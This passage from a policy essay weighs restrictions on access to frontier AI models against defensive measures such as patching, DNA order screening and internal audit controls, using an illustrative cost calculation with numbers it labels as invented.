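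Excluded countries can't always use open-weight models instead. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI accelerators. Users elsewhere can download Kimi K3, but they must rent a foreign machine to run it or use a smaller model.

Small firms face a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic requires small testers without accreditation to show a year in business, so a new, unaccredited security company has to compete without the tools its established rivals use.

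Exclusion also makes control harder to maintain. RUSI reports that British companies including BAE Systems have announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and that the European Commission plans more European AI tools and infrastructure. A common regime would need the cooperation of each new developer that can reach the frontier. A government that cuts off its allies to prevent misuse may therefore weaken the fourth premise, that everyone whose cooperation matters will restrict access.

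RUSI sees reasonable arguments for graded access, in which vetted experts get different versions of a model, and objects mainly to unpublished criteria. It proposes a shared, published set of access levels, with rules on what triggers a review and how long access lasts. This would cost little and would help an excluded country plan, though the published rules could still exclude it.

### Capture in both directions

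Critics of central control warn of two kinds of "capture". Brookings warns that a handful of closed-model companies would shape regulation to keep competitors out. Truth on the Market similarly argues that banning open weights would give a few American firms a legally protected market. RUSI warns of the reverse, that governments will shape the companies. Without a common standard, each company negotiates alone with the US government, and one that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk is badly placed to refuse its demands. A company may also want to become a trusted partner because that helps it win government contracts.

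The evidence for RUSI's version is better. Anthropic accepted wide commitments after the June order, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when the government asked. The case that incumbents are writing the rules rests more on their motives. They do have a motive, and the secrecy of the American review framework favours the large companies that know its contents. But people familiar with the framework said it would exempt open-weight models, an exemption that a company selling closed models would be unlikely to request.

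Power can become concentrated without any improper influence. If two companies hold the best hacking models and one government can switch both off, a single bad decision affects every defender who relies on them. The EU has at least published its procedure, and RUSI contrasts the AI Office's statutory power to evaluate models with the US government's classified threshold.

### Misuse by the gatekeepers

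Rules about which customers may use a model don't bind the company that owns it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can, which makes internal use a main source of both benefit and risk. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed", as Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

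Even perfect vetting of the public would not stop an employee from using an unfiltered model to break into a competitor's network, or a government from demanding one to spy on its critics. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about domestic surveillance. Whether the Pentagon's plans counted as misuse is a political question, but the episode shows how much depends on one company's willingness to refuse, since another company might have agreed without telling anyone.

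Publishing weights would reduce a dishonest insider's advantage over everyone else, but it wouldn't solve this, because companies would still keep their newest models to themselves for a while. Internal controls address the problem more directly. A company can log its staff's use of unfiltered models, require a second person to approve each removal of safeguards, and let an outside auditor read the logs. The September accord between the White House and six companies provides for an auditor, who could do this if the job included checking what staff do with the models. These controls would do little against a government determined to misuse a model and able to order the auditor to stay silent.

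### Whether restriction moves the danger elsewhere

*The Open Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative may shift risk rather than reduce it, because people will turn to unofficial tools and to suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody monitors use.

Gomes's main evidence is chip smuggling and a survey about employees' use of prohibited AI tools. One smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025. In the survey, which the research firm Gartner conducted among 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their employers had prohibited.

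The smuggling shows that determined buyers get round restrictions on chips, which is some reason to expect the same with models. The survey is less helpful, because an employee who secretly uses a public chatbot is hidden from the employer but visible to the chatbot's provider, so the activity moves to a company that monitors it. Neither finding is direct evidence of whether would-be attackers switch to another model after one refuses them.

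Hugging Face made that move as a defender. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September cases switched to weaker Claude models when the stronger ones blocked the work. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks used a tool running on a DeepSeek model, but there is no public sign that a closed provider had refused them first. Displacement is therefore plausible and has happened in individual cases, but these cases don't show how common it is among attackers.

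Attackers who do move to open-weight models can choose among many altered versions. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

Gomes proposes building controls into the chips. New accelerators would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to approved installations, and lose some of their capability if they missed a regular check-in. Accelerators already in use would remain outside the scheme for years. The scheme would also need the cooperation of Nvidia and TSMC, which dominate the design and manufacture of such chips, so it would replace one small group of gatekeepers with another.

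### Protecting the target instead

The main alternative to restricting AI is to make its misuse less harmful. This works whether the person misusing it has a copy of Kimi K3 with the safeguards removed or is a customer of Anthropic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and concludes that resilience to their risks is critical.

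For software, this means finding and repairing flaws faster and getting the repairs installed. PHP's experience suggests that money would help most if it paid for people who know a project's code well. AI companies had already supplied the models and the audits, but the project lacked people who understood its memory management. It also lacked a procedure for choosing between imperfect repairs, and has since begun moving from consensus to majority decisions, a change that needs no funding.

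For pathogens, one good place to intervene is the purchase of DNA. A virus designed on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it, and most people would have to order at least some of the material. Many DNA manufacturers compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work regardless of which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one at all. But not every manufacturer screens orders, and a buyer can split an order between several companies. The screening software also needs updating. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that the DNA encoding them passed screening. Software makers then issued updates that caught most of the redesigned sequences.

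Governments can also act against harmful conduct, by prosecuting intruders or freezing the proceeds of fraud. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* favours regulating high-risk applications instead of models, so that the people most responsible for a harm are directly liable for it. This approach is fairer to honest users than a filter, but it does little to deter a hacker protected by a hostile government, and it comes too late to prevent a pandemic.

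Truth on the Market opposes restriction, but it proposes that providers police their own services, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use, and so can stop abuse at the lowest cost. This amounts to central control of hosted models, so its actual objection is to extending that control to published weights.

### Resilience or non-proliferation

Two works from 2025 set out the opposing positions. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues for resilience, which is society's ability to limit the damage from AI and recover from it, whoever has the technology. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, as governments try to do with nuclear material. It combines this with economic competition and deterrence between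 states. Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly will AI change the world? | Over decades, because people and institutions adopt technology slowly | Perhaps very quickly, so states must prepare now |
| Can anyone contain it? | No, because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling | To a useful degree, by tracking chips and guarding weights |
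| Whom does it favour? | Often defenders, who can use the same tools first | Attackers, in biology and wherever systems are slow to patch |
| What if control fails? | A society that relied on it is fragile | The capability can't be recalled, so prevention has to come first |

Events have supported Narayanan and Kapoor's view of containment, at least for hacking. Chinese developers published GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro despite American chip controls. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly answer that nobody has tried their whole programme, which also requires governments to stop anyone from publishing dangerous weights.

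The premise that slow institutions would give society time to adjust has held up less well. In the PHP case, the slow institution was the defender. PHP's maintainers had to reach agreement, protect thousands of extensions and persuade millions of administrators to install an update, while an attacker has to do none of this. Slow adoption may well limit AI's effect on hospitals or law firms without limiting how much it helps attackers.

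Whether AI favours attackers or defenders depends on the software. Mozilla used its early access to repair hundreds of flaws and can update most Firefox users within weeks. The warning by Hendrycks and colleagues about slow repairs applies to the half of vulnerable PHP systems that may never receive a patch, since better AI won't help servers that nobody maintains.

The last disagreement is partly about emphasis. A sensible government would want caution before publication and would also build defences assuming that caution will fail.

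### Software flaws and engineered pathogens

A simple calculation shows how the balance changes between the two threats. Suppose that restriction delays attackers by 150 days, the time an open-weight model takes to catch up. It also slows defence, because fewer defenders can use the new model. Restriction therefore shortens the dangerous period only if the delay to attackers is longer than the delay to defenders:

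days saved = delay to attackers − delay to defenders

The formula applies where defence takes longer than the delay to attackers, as in every row below. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Days to defend, broad access | Days to defend, restricted access | Days exposed, broad access | Days exposed, restricted access | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server software whose maintainers get early access | 100 | 180 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
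| Server software whose maintainers don't | 100 | 300 | 100 | 150 | −50 |
| Engineered pathogen | 3,650 | 3,650 | 3,650 | 3,500 | 150 |

For software, whether restriction helps or does damage depends on which partners get early access. A programme that includes the people who maintain the code cuts exposure by 70 days, while one that leaves them out adds 50 days. If each exposed day costs $10 million, the first saves $700 million and the second loses $500 million.

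For pathogens, restriction hardly slows the defence, because nobody needs a frontier model to improve ventilation or stockpile masks. Restriction therefore gains the full 150 days, though the defences take ten years and this is only 4% of that time. The value of those days depends on the scale of harm. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and the chance that somebody causes one with the model's help is one in a million each day, or about 0.4% over ten years. The expected loss is then also $10 million a day, and restriction saves $1.5 billion. If the daily chance is one in 100 million, restriction saves $15 million, and the loss of legitimate biology research could easily cost more than that.

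Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. According to the Belfer Center, risk assessment teams at frontier developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological attack as a credible concern, but that judgment is consistent with both estimates. The calculation also leaves out the vaccine researchers a restriction may slow down.

Even so, the fifth premise is easier to defend in biology than in software. In biology, the possible harm is far larger, a narrow filter leaves most users unaffected, and the defences barely depend on the restricted tool. In software, the premise holds for short restrictions that give people who can fix the software access to the model. It probably fails for long or broad restrictions, because defenders have to wait while attackers use whatever models they can download.

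### Where restriction and defence help or hinder each other

Restriction and defence work well together when restriction gives defenders time to act. A Lawfare article recommends using AI systems that can find unknown software flaws to fix those flaws before hackers get the same systems, as Project Glasswing did with Mythos Preview.

These safeguards also work better together because they catch different people. Someone who gets past a model's filter with a clever prompt still has to persuade a DNA company that they run a laboratory. If the filter stops 80% of those who try to make a pathogen and DNA screening independently stops 80% of the rest, 4% get through. The true figure would be higher, because the most skilled people will tend to evade both.

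A rule meant to stop attackers can also stop defenders, as when a filter blocks exploit code in a defender's logs. Secrecy causes a similar conflict. PHP's maintainers shared their fix early so that distributors could deliver it as soon as the flaws became public. Telling more companies made a quick rollout more likely but also increased the risk of a leak. A provider has the same problem when choosing partners for a restricted model.

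RUSI also warns that concern about frontier models may distract from basic measures such as secure logins, resistance to phishing and checks on suppliers' software. These measures protect against attackers using any AI model or none, and most organisations can take them without waiting for an AI company to approve their application for access.
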